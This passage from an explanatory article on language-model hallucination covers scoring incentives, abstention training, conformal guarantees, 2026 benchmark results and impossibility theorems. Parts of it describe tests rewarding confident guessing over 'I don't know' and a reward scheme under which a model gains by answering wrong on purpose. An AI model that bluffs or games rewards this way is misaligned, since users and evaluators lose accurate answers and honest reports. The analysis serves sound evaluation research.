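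These numbers depend on how well the model's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. If the model were 73% confident in every answer, it would still be calibrated, but a threshold could only accept all of its answers or reject them all. A model with too little memory can have the same problem, since it may give facts and falsehoods identical scores.

### Why tests reward guessing

Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucinations survive later training partly because of how developers test their models. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. Under this rule, a guess never scores less than "I don't know". At least one possible response must be right, so whatever a test-taker believes, some guess has a higher expected score than abstaining.

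On a test about 1,000 strangers' birthdays, a model that guesses at random scores 2.7 points on average and gives about 997 wrong dates. A model that answers "I don't know" every time scores zero, so it ranks lower.

Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used benchmarks in 2025. Nine grade answers as right or wrong and give no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale, but its instructions suggest that "I don't know" could score lower than a fair answer containing a hallucination. Several of the benchmarks also use a language model to grade answers, and it may occasionally mark a bluff as correct.

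IBM's *The hidden incentives driving AI hallucinations* describes an example from SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini looked more accurate than a small GPT-5 model but was wrong 75% of the time. The GPT-5 model abstained far more often and made fewer mistakes.

A special test for hallucination doesn't remove the incentive to guess if developers still compete on the other tests. Web search doesn't remove it either, because a right-or-wrong test still rewards a guess whenever the search finds nothing useful.

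### Confidence targets

The remedy that Kalai and colleagues propose is to subtract points for wrong answers and to state the penalty in the question. The instructions would tell the model to answer only if it is more than t confident, because a mistake costs t/(1 − t) points, a right answer earns 1 and "I don't know" earns 0. If the model's answer has probability p of being right, its expected score is

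p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

Multiplying by 1 − t gives p(1 − t) − (1 − p)t, which simplifies to p − t. Answering therefore beats abstaining exactly when p is greater than t.

For t = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (The 2025 paper misprints it as 2.) If a model is 80% confident, its expected score from answering is 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points, so it should answer. At 70%, the expected score is 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2, so it should abstain. A random guess at a birthday loses almost three points on average.

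For the 100 invented questions, the scores under four penalties are:

| Penalty for a wrong answer | Answers everything | Answers above 50% | Answers above 75% | Answers above 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (t = 0) | **73** | 71 | 65 | 49 |
| 1 (t = 0.5) | 46 | **62** | 60 | 48 |
| 3 (t = 0.75) | −8 | 44 | **50** | 46 |
| 9 (t = 0.9) | −170 | −10 | 20 | **40** |

The right amount of caution depends on the penalty, so no fixed policy is best under every penalty. A single model can adjust its caution if the question includes the penalty. Kalai and colleagues call this behavioural calibration, and an examiner can check for it by asking the same questions with different values of t.

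Exams have long penalized wrong answers, including India's JEE and NEET and earlier versions of the American SAT. Researchers on hallucination have studied such penalties too, usually without telling the model what the penalty was. Kalai and colleagues want the confidence target stated openly and built into mainstream tests, including those for programming. One mainstream ranking has since moved partway in this direction. According to *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, Artificial Analysis' main index combines nine tests, one of which, AA-Omniscience, deducts a point for every wrong answer.

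Stating a target works only if the model can estimate its confidence and act on it. DeepSeek-V3 gave three wrong birthdays even though the prompt told it to answer only if it knew. The scheme also treats all errors as equally bad and all abstentions as equally unhelpful. A model that is unsure of the day but confident of the season could say "sometime in autumn", which is more useful than a wrong date or "I don't know".

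### Training models to abstain

Developers can use the same scores as rewards in reinforcement learning. For each question, the training program samples a group of responses, scores them, and makes the responses with above-average scores more probable.

*TruthRL* (2025) compares two kinds of reward. With a right-or-wrong reward, abstentions and false answers score the same, and training quickly reduced abstention to almost nothing. This directly supports the argument about tests, because the scoring rule alone caused the drop. With a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer, the model kept abstaining at a meaningful rate. Abstention became more common on questions where the sampled responses were all either wrong or abstentions, and less common where at least one was right.

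*TIAR* (2026) notes that rewards of 1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer set the threshold for answering at 50%, because the expected reward for answering is 2p − 1, where p is the model's chance of being right. It replaces the 0 with a reward that rises to 1 as p falls to zero. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026), which trains models that can search the web, gives a right answer 1, a wrong answer 0 and an abstention 1 − p, with an adjustment if the model abstains too much or too little. Before that adjustment, answering has the higher expected reward when p is greater than 1 − p, so the threshold is again 50%. These rewards can speed up learning, but a developer who wants a model to be 90% sure before it answers needs a larger penalty for errors.

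*Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) varied the reward for abstaining on medical multiple-choice questions. With a reward of 0.3, Qwen-3-4B abstained on 41.0% of questions, and its wrong answers fell from 32.5% to 10.3%. Its right answers also fell, from at most 67.5% to 48.7%, a loss of up to 19 percentage points against a 22-point drop in wrong answers. This is still better than abstaining on the same number of questions at random, which would have left about 19% wrong.

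The smaller Granite-3.3-2B was much more sensitive to the reward. It never abstained at −0.5 and abstained on every question at 0.3. The training also failed to reduce hallucination on open-ended questions, where the original model rarely answered "I don't know", so there were few such answers to reinforce.

A scoring rule may favour the right behaviour and still be hard to train with. *KARL* (2026) describes how training can get stuck once a model always abstains. If every response in a group is "I don't know", all of them receive the same reward, so none is above average and learning stops. To avoid this, KARL trains in two stages, first exploring what the model knows and then adjusting how often it abstains. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) derives such failures mathematically and presents them as a caveat to Kalai and colleagues' proposal.

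An alternative is to have the model always answer and also report its confidence, leaving a program to decide which answers to show. The reward can then combine a points for a right answer with a penalty of b times the squared gap between the stated confidence and the result, counted as 1 for right and 0 for wrong. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* argues that correctness must have the larger weight. We can see why by considering a model with a probability p of being right. If it answers as well as it can and reports p honestly, it expects

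ap − bp(1 − p)

If the model deliberately gives a wrong answer and reports zero confidence, it scores 0. With a = 1, b = 2 and p = 0.2, the honest answer scores −0.12 on average, so the model does better by answering wrongly on purpose. If a is at least as large as b, the honest answer always has the higher average score.

### Guarantees from held-out questions

Conformal methods keep the rate of wrong answers below a chosen limit by setting a threshold on a score for each answer, such as how well several samples agree. They need a set of questions with known answers, but they don't require retraining the model or assuming that its confidence is calibrated.

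Suppose a developer has 999 such questions and wants the model to answer at most 5% of future questions incorrectly. The developer runs the model on all 999 and picks the lowest threshold that no more than 49 wrong answers exceed.

This works because the next user's question can be treated as the 1,000th, if it comes from the same source as the others. Even if the model gets this question wrong, at most 50 of the 1,000 are wrong at the chosen threshold. A developer who could see all 1,000 results and allowed 50 errors would therefore choose the same threshold or a lower one. At that threshold, the user's question is no more likely to be among the errors than any other, so the chance of a wrong answer is at most 50/1,000, or 5%. The chosen threshold is at least as strict, so its chance of a wrong answer is no higher.

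*Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention* (Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues, 2024) applied this approach to closed-book questions. The method kept the error rate within its limit. It abstained much less than methods based on token probabilities on a dataset with long responses, and performed about as well as those methods on short trivia answers.

Grading free text means deciding whether two differently worded answers match, and that decision needs its own threshold. *Aligning Model Properties via Conformal Risk Control* (2024) shows how to set both thresholds from one collection of questions.

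The 5% limit in this procedure applies to errors as a share of all questions, including those the model declines. If asked for strangers' birthdays, a model could answer 5% of the questions, get almost every one wrong, and still satisfy the guarantee. The limit is also an average, so errors can be much more common on some subjects than on others.

The guarantee fails if users start asking different questions. Suppose 90% of the developer's questions concern famous people, about whom the model gives wrong answers 1% of the time. The other 10% concern obscure people, about whom it is wrong 30% of the time. The overall error rate is 3.9%, below 5%. If half of users' questions concern obscure people, the error rate at the same threshold rises to 15.5%.

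One response is to keep adjusting the threshold as questions arrive. *Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback* (2025) tests such methods on sequences of 30,000 questions that switch between two datasets, Natural Questions and TriviaQA. These methods need continuing feedback from someone who can check which answers were right.

### Leading models in 2026

The most useful current figures come from AA-Omniscience, a benchmark that covers subjects such as law, health, business and software engineering. *AA-Omniscience* (2025) describes the aim as testing both recall and the ability to abstain when knowledge is insufficient. Models must answer from memory, without web search. The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, which corresponds to a confidence target of 50%. Artificial Analysis (2025) released 600 of the questions, which it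 described as 10% of the set.

In early November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest net score on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, at 54. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 46, though Fable 5.1 answered the most questions correctly, at 68%.

Artificial Analysis also reports a "hallucination rate", which is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model did not get right, including abstentions and partly right answers. Gemini 4 Carbon's rate was 11%. Combining this rate with the net score gives the approximate shares of all questions in the table below. The row for Claude Mythos Preview comes from 100Q-Hard, Anthropic's internal set of difficult questions, as reported in *Honesty & Hallucinations*, an online presentation of the company's results.

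| Model | Test, without tools | Right | Wrong | Abstained or partly right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | AA-Omniscience v1.1, November 2026 | 59% | 5% | 37% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (max) | AA-Omniscience v1.1, November 2026 | 68% | 22% | 10% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (max) | AA-Omniscience v1, September 2026 | 67% | 24% | 9% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 100Q-Hard, April 2026 | 60% | 27% | 13% |

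The two versions of AA-Omniscience aren't directly comparable, because v1.1 leaves out questions that had become too easy.

Of the questions each model answered, Gemini 4 Carbon got about 7% wrong and Fable 5.1 about 24%. Fable 5.1 would score higher under right-or-wrong grading, 68 to 59. With a penalty of three points per error, Carbon would score about 45 and Fable 5.1 about 2, although Fable 5.1 might abstain more if the instructions stated that penalty.

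Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) describes Carbon in its headline as the least likely to hallucinate. But another Google model, Gemini 4 Argon, had a lower hallucination rate, 4%. Since Argon's net score was outside the top three, it must have answered fewer than half of the questions correctly. In September, the lowest rate that Artificial Analysis reported was 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model. It abstained or gave partly right answers on nearly all of the questions it didn't answer correctly, which a model can do without knowing much.

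Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), published on 1 September, reports a net score of 0.57 for Claude Mythos 5.1 on the public questions, again without web search. Mythos 5.1 abstained less than its predecessor, Mythos 5, and gave more right answers and more wrong ones. Its net score was slightly lower than that of Mythos 5, but the difference was within the margin of error. A penalty of three points per wrong answer would have favoured Mythos 5, because each extra wrong answer would cancel three extra right ones.

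Mythos 5.1 has the same weights as Fable 5.1, which scored only 43 in Artificial Analysis's September results. The tests used different sets of questions, and Fable 5.1 has extra safeguards that can pass a question to another model, so a developer's own score isn't directly comparable with an independent one.

Short questions also make abstention unusually simple. In a long answer, a model has to leave out the claims it is unsure of and keep the rest. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often* describes HalluHard, which uses 950 opening questions about law, medicine, research and programming, each followed by two more from a simulated user. Claude Opus 4.5, an older model, hallucinated in about 60% of cases without web search and about 30% with it. On the research questions, search reduced its invented or incorrect references from 38.6% to 7%, but 29.5%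 of its claims still lacked support in the source it cited. Models that reasoned for longer wrote more detailed answers, with more claims that could be wrong.

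## Do the impossibility proofs show that hallucination cannot be eliminated?

The best-known impossibility proof shows that no computer program can answer every question correctly in every conceivable world. It doesn't show that a program must make false statements often, or that it must make any if it can say "I don't know". Other proofs, about learning a language from examples, show that a program can eventually stop producing false statements, though often only if it also leaves out some true ones.

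### The diagonal argument

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, imagine a world in which every input has exactly one right output, given by a function f called the ground truth. They define a language model as any program that always finishes and returns an output. It hallucinates if, however much training it has had, its output differs from f's on at least one of the infinitely many possible inputs.

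The proof uses a method that Georg Cantor invented to show that some infinite sets are larger than others. Suppose we number all the questions and all the models of some kind, counting each stage of a model's training as a separate model. We can then build a ground truth that makes every model wrong at least once. For question 1 we pick any answer except model 1's, for question 2 any answer except model 2's, and so on.

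To make every model wrong infinitely often, we pick an answer to each question that differs from the answers of all the models up to that number. Model 1 is then wrong from question 1 onwards, model 2 from question 2 onwards, and so on. With invented answers, the start of the list might look like this:

| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 | Question 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 4 | 7 | 1 | 0 |
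| Model 2 | 5 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Model 3 | 0 | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| Model 4 | 4 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| Truth that contradicts each model once | 5 | 3 | 6 | 2 |
| Truth that contradicts each model infinitely often | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

The fifth row adds 1 to the answers on the diagonal (4, 2, 5 and 1). The last row uses the smallest number that none of the models so far has given. Model 3 gets question 1 right in that row, but gets question 3 and every later question wrong.

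The same steps work for a list containing a single model, so for any model there is some ground truth on which it fails infinitely often. Xu and colleagues conclude that hallucination "cannot be eliminated in the real world". They add that voting among models or asking a model to check itself can't eliminate it either, because the combined system is also a program.

### What the argument leaves open

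We chose the right answers in the table only to differ from the models' outputs, so they have no meaning. The theorem therefore shows that every model fails in some possible world, but not that it fails in the actual one. Xu and colleagues try to extend the result to the real world by calling their formal world a part of it, but a ground truth invented to differ from a model's outputs need not match any facts.

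We also can't infer from the argument how often a model will be wrong in practice, or on which questions. A program can store any finite list of birthdays, so the question of Kalai's birthday isn't computationally hard. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their result doesn't explain hallucinations on problems within a model's computational abilities.

Under the proofs' strict definition, "I don't know" is an error unless it is the ground truth. But the proofs also cover models that may refuse to answer. A model that always refuses never hallucinates, but one that answers any question outside its training data will be wrong in some formal world. This conclusion is weak because that world need not be ours. For example, if a model uses a calculator to work out that 17 × 24 is 408, it is wrong only in a world with different arithmetic.

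Xu and colleagues say that the theorem doesn't apply to models that receive outside knowledge, for example from a database or a search engine. This is true only if the knowledge comes from the ground truth itself, as when people look up new facts and add them to the database. A fixed database and the program that reads it together form another program, so the diagonal argument also applies to them.

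*A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) treats the theorem as a practical limit and advises developers to reduce and manage hallucination instead of trying to eliminate it. This advice may be sensible, but the evidence for it comes from experiments with real models, not from this proof.

The paper says more about problems that take too much computation. One is listing every string of n characters made from two letters. For n = 20 there are more than a million strings, and each extra character doubles the number. A model whose running time grows only as a fixed power of n can't finish the list once n is large enough. Other problems, such as the SAT problems that Stav and colleagues used to test self-review, are beyond such models only if a widely believed conjecture, P ≠ NP, is true. Even then, the limit only rules out solving every case, so a high success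 rate like DeepSeek V3.1's is still possible. A model that runs out of time can also say so, which is not a false statement.

### Infinitely many errors can be rare

*Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (Suzuki, He and colleagues, 2025) accepts the diagonal argument but denies that it explains the failures of real models. The paper strengthens the argument by constructing a single ground truth on which every possible program errs infinitely often. No program can compute this ground truth, because a program that did would never err.

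The probability that a user asks any question from an infinite set can be very small. Suppose users ask question 1 half of the time, question 2 a quarter of the time, and question i with probability (1/2)ⁱ. A model that knows only the first ten answers is wrong on infinitely many questions, but users see an error only (1/2)¹⁰ of the time, or about once in 1,000 questions. If it knows the first 20 answers, they see one about once in a million questions.

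Suzuki and colleagues prove that some training method can push the error rate below any chosen level, with probability as close to 1 as desired. For this to work, the training questions must be drawn independently from the same distribution as users' questions, every training answer must be acceptable, and there must be enough training data. The ground truth can be anything, including the one for which every program makes errors. If developers know how rare long questions are, they can calculate in advance how much data is enough.

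The proof uses a program that memorizes its training data. The program repeats the stored answer to any question it has seen before and returns an empty text for any other. The paper counts an empty text as a hallucination unless it is an acceptable answer, but an empty text contains no false statement. If a hallucination is a plausible falsehood, this program never hallucinates, and the theorem is about how often the program has an answer.

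The amount of data is also unrealistic. With 26 letters and a space, there are about 4 × 10²⁸ possible texts of up to 20 characters, and the paper's formula requires more training examples than that if users' questions are mostly that length. Suzuki and colleagues prove that, without assumptions about the ground truth or the language, no method can avoid exponential growth in the data required in the worst case. They don't claim that real models need this much data, since real language has patterns a model can learn.

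This result is compatible with the bound for calibrated models, which applies to a training set of a given size. The memorizing program cannot answer questions about facts missing from that set.

### The comparison with Shannon

Suzuki and colleagues cite Shannon's source coding theorem to argue that rare errors are acceptable in practice. The theorem is about compressing data, not correcting errors on a noisy channel. It shows that a compressor can ignore nearly all possible messages if their total probability is small.

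Suppose someone wants to record 1,000 tosses of a coin that lands heads 10% of the time. There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible records, but fewer than 2⁵⁵⁸ of them have 130 heads or fewer. A code that covers only those records needs 558 bits instead of 1,000. It has no codeword for almost all possible records, yet it fails only about once in a thousand uses.

The comparison supports the claim that the probability of an error matters more than the number of inputs that could cause one, but it doesn't show that a language model's errors are rare. The designer of the coin code knows the probabilities, and the encoder can detect when a record has too many heads and send a warning. A model that makes up a birthday may give no warning. Rare questions can also matter a lot to the people who ask them, and Suzuki and colleagues accept that the tolerable error rate depends on the application.

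### Generating valid text without identifying the language

Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024), in *Language Generation in the Limit*, ask whether a program can learn to produce only valid text from examples alone. A language here is any infinite set of strings, such as all grammatical sentences or all true statements. An adversary secretly picks one language from a list that the program knows, then reveals its strings one at a time so that each one eventually appears. After each example, the program must output a string it hasn't been shown. Nobody tells it whether the string was valid. The program succeeds if, from some point on, all of its outputs belong to the secret language.

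Suppose every language on the list is a set of whole numbers with equal gaps. Some start at a particular number and continue upwards forever, and others extend forever in both directions. After the program receives 5 and 8, the gap could be 3 or 1, but either way the language must contain 11, 14, 17 and so on. The program can safely output those numbers without identifying which language the adversary chose.

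Identifying the language is much harder. The adversary can reveal 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on until the program guesses "all whole numbers from 0 up". It then reveals −1 and continues upwards until the program guesses "all whole numbers from −1 up", then reveals −2, and so on. If the program at some point stops making the guess the adversary is waiting for, the adversary keeps counting upwards forever, and the program never names the right language. If the program always makes that guess eventually, the adversary reveals every whole number, so the right answer was "all whole numbers" and the program has been wrong infinitely often. Mark Gold in 1967 and Dana Angluin in 1980 showed that identification is impossible for most interesting lists of languages.

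Kleinberg and Mullainathan prove that generation is possible for every list of languages, even an infinite one. A generator cannot simply use the first language on the list that fits all the examples, because the list may start with a language that is too large, such as the set of all strings, which no example will ever contradict.

Their method therefore favors smaller languages. At step t, it discards any of the first t languages that lacks one of the examples. It keeps a remaining language only if that language lies inside every earlier one that fits the examples. These languages form a chain, each inside the one before, and the method generates from the last.

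The true language eventually joins this chain and stays there. Only finitely many languages come before it on the list, and any that doesn't contain the whole true language is missing at least one of the true language's strings. The adversary must eventually reveal that string, and the program then discards the language that lacks it. *On Characterizations for Language Generation* (2024) explains that every language after the true one in the chain is a subset of it, so generating from those languages is safe.

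The program never detects when it has reached this stage, so the theorem gives no limit on the number of errors before then. If the list is finite, the program can always generate correctly after a fixed number of examples. *Exploring Facets of Language Generation in the Limit* (2024) notes that this number doesn't depend on which language the adversary chose or on the order of the examples.

The theorem also requires that the possible languages can be put in a numbered list, so it doesn't cover arbitrary facts about an endless series of people. Suppose each language has one sentence per person, giving that person's birthday. By Cantor's argument, no list can include every possible assignment of birthdays. If the true dates are random, a program guessing the birthday of someone the adversary hasn't yet mentioned is right one time in 365, however many other birthdays it has seen, so it never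 stops making errors.

### What breadth costs

If the rules allow several wordings of the same fact, a program could succeed at this game by endlessly rewording facts it has already seen. Kleinberg and Mullainathan point out that their method may generate from an ever narrower part of the true language, and they ask whether this can be avoided.

*On the Limits of Language Generation* (Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas, 2024) shows that a generator usually can't combine breadth with avoiding false strings, if breadth means being able to produce every true string not yet seen. The proof covers generators that assign a probability to each string, and it requires that probability to be zero for every false string. For any collection of languages that can't be identified from examples, no generator in a large class can eventually meet both requirements. The class includes all programs that write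 one token at a time. Kalavasis and colleagues report that later work extended the result to generators of every kind, under a slightly different condition on the collection.

In the number example, suppose the generator has seen every whole number from −7 to 50. If the language continues below −7, breadth requires the generator to be able to output −8, but if the language starts at −7, −8 is false. A generator that always got this right eventually would in effect have identified the language, which is impossible.

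The task is much easier for a generator that gives up breadth. When the examples are random draws from the true language, the probability that it can still produce a false string falls exponentially with the number of examples.

Full breadth is a very strict requirement. If a generator only has to produce at least half of the true language, it can eventually stop making errors. Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang (2026), in *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation*, attribute this result to Kleinberg and Wei and say it holds for any listable collection. To measure the share produced, they put the strings in a fixed order and take the fraction of the first n true strings that the generator ever outputs, as n grows. No method can guarantee more than half, because the adversary may reveal the other half before the generator produces it.

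False examples can remove the conflict. If someone labels strings as true or false, the generator can use the first language on the list that fits all the labels. Every wrong language disagrees with the true one about some string, and the label for that string eventually rules the wrong language out. Kalavasis and colleagues take this as theoretical support for training models on human feedback after pretraining. But a single "false" label helps very little with arbitrary facts. Learning that a stranger's birthday is not 3 July rules out one date in 365 and provides about 0.004 bits of information.

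### What a permitted error rate buys

Panigrahi and colleagues change the game so that the generator may keep making errors forever, as long as the long-run share of steps with errors stays below a limit. This does not affect whether generation is possible for listable collections, where a generator can already avoid all but finitely many errors, but it matters for larger collections.

Even a permitted error rate of zero helps, because a generator can make infinitely many errors while their share of the steps shrinks to zero. To prove this, Panigrahi and colleagues use a branching tree in which each node at level i holds i strings. A language consists of all the strings along one endless path from the root. When the adversary reveals a string from a node, the generator can safely output any other string from that node. The generator can be forced into an error only when the adversary has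 just revealed the last string in a node, because it must then guess which branch comes next, and the adversary can always take the other one.

These errors never stop, but they become rarer as the nodes get larger. The adversary needs at least 1 + 2 + … + 100 = 5,050 steps to use up 100 nodes, so at most 2% of those steps are errors. After 500,500 steps, the error rate is at most 0.2%.

For every error rate above zero, there is also a collection that a generator can handle at that rate but at no lower one. For some collections, no generator can achieve an error rate below 100%. If the language can be any infinite set of whole numbers, the adversary can always reveal a number larger than any that either player has mentioned, so the generator never outputs a correct number.

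Allowing errors doesn't necessarily increase breadth. Panigrahi and colleagues construct a collection of languages for which a generator can eventually avoid all errors but can cover only a vanishing share of the true language, and allowing errors at any rate does not increase that share. It is not known whether more errors would allow more breadth for any other collection.

A low error rate can also be misleading, because a generator could output the same true string thousands of times between new false ones. Most of its distinct statements would then be false. Panigrahi and colleagues therefore also study a version that forbids repetition, and find that the minimum error rate varies across collections in a similar way.

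### Which results apply to a deployed system

These papers measure failure in different ways:

| Paper | What counts as failure | What it establishes about frequency |
|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | A wrong output on even one input | Nothing |
| Suzuki and colleagues | The chance that a user's question gets an unacceptable output | It can approach zero with enough data |
| Kleinberg and Mullainathan | False or already revealed strings that never stop | Errors end at an unknown time |
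| Kalavasis and colleagues | Any chance of a false string, or no chance of a true one | Nothing, if both requirements apply |
| Panigrahi and colleagues | The long-run share of steps with a false or already revealed string | A minimum for specially built collections |

Suzuki and colleagues' measure is the closest to what users experience. Its main weakness is how it treats "I don't know". If that answer is never acceptable, an honest admission of ignorance counts as a hallucination, and if it is always acceptable, a program that always says "I don't know" gets a perfect score. A user needs separate figures for right answers, wrong answers and abstentions.

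The conflict between validity and breadth matters for real systems because developers face a similar choice when they set a threshold for abstention. But the theorems assume an adversary and unlimited time, so developers can't use them to predict how many true answers a model will withhold at a particular threshold. The bound for calibrated models and the memory bound are more useful for estimating errors because they depend on quantities that researchers can estimate, such as the share of facts seen once and the number of bits stored per fact.

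The diagonal argument matters least in practice. A deployed model accepts prompts only up to a maximum length, so the number of possible prompts is finite. In principle, a table could give a right answer or "I don't know" for each of them. Such a table would be far too large to build, and many of the answers are unknown, but the diagonal argument doesn't rule it out.
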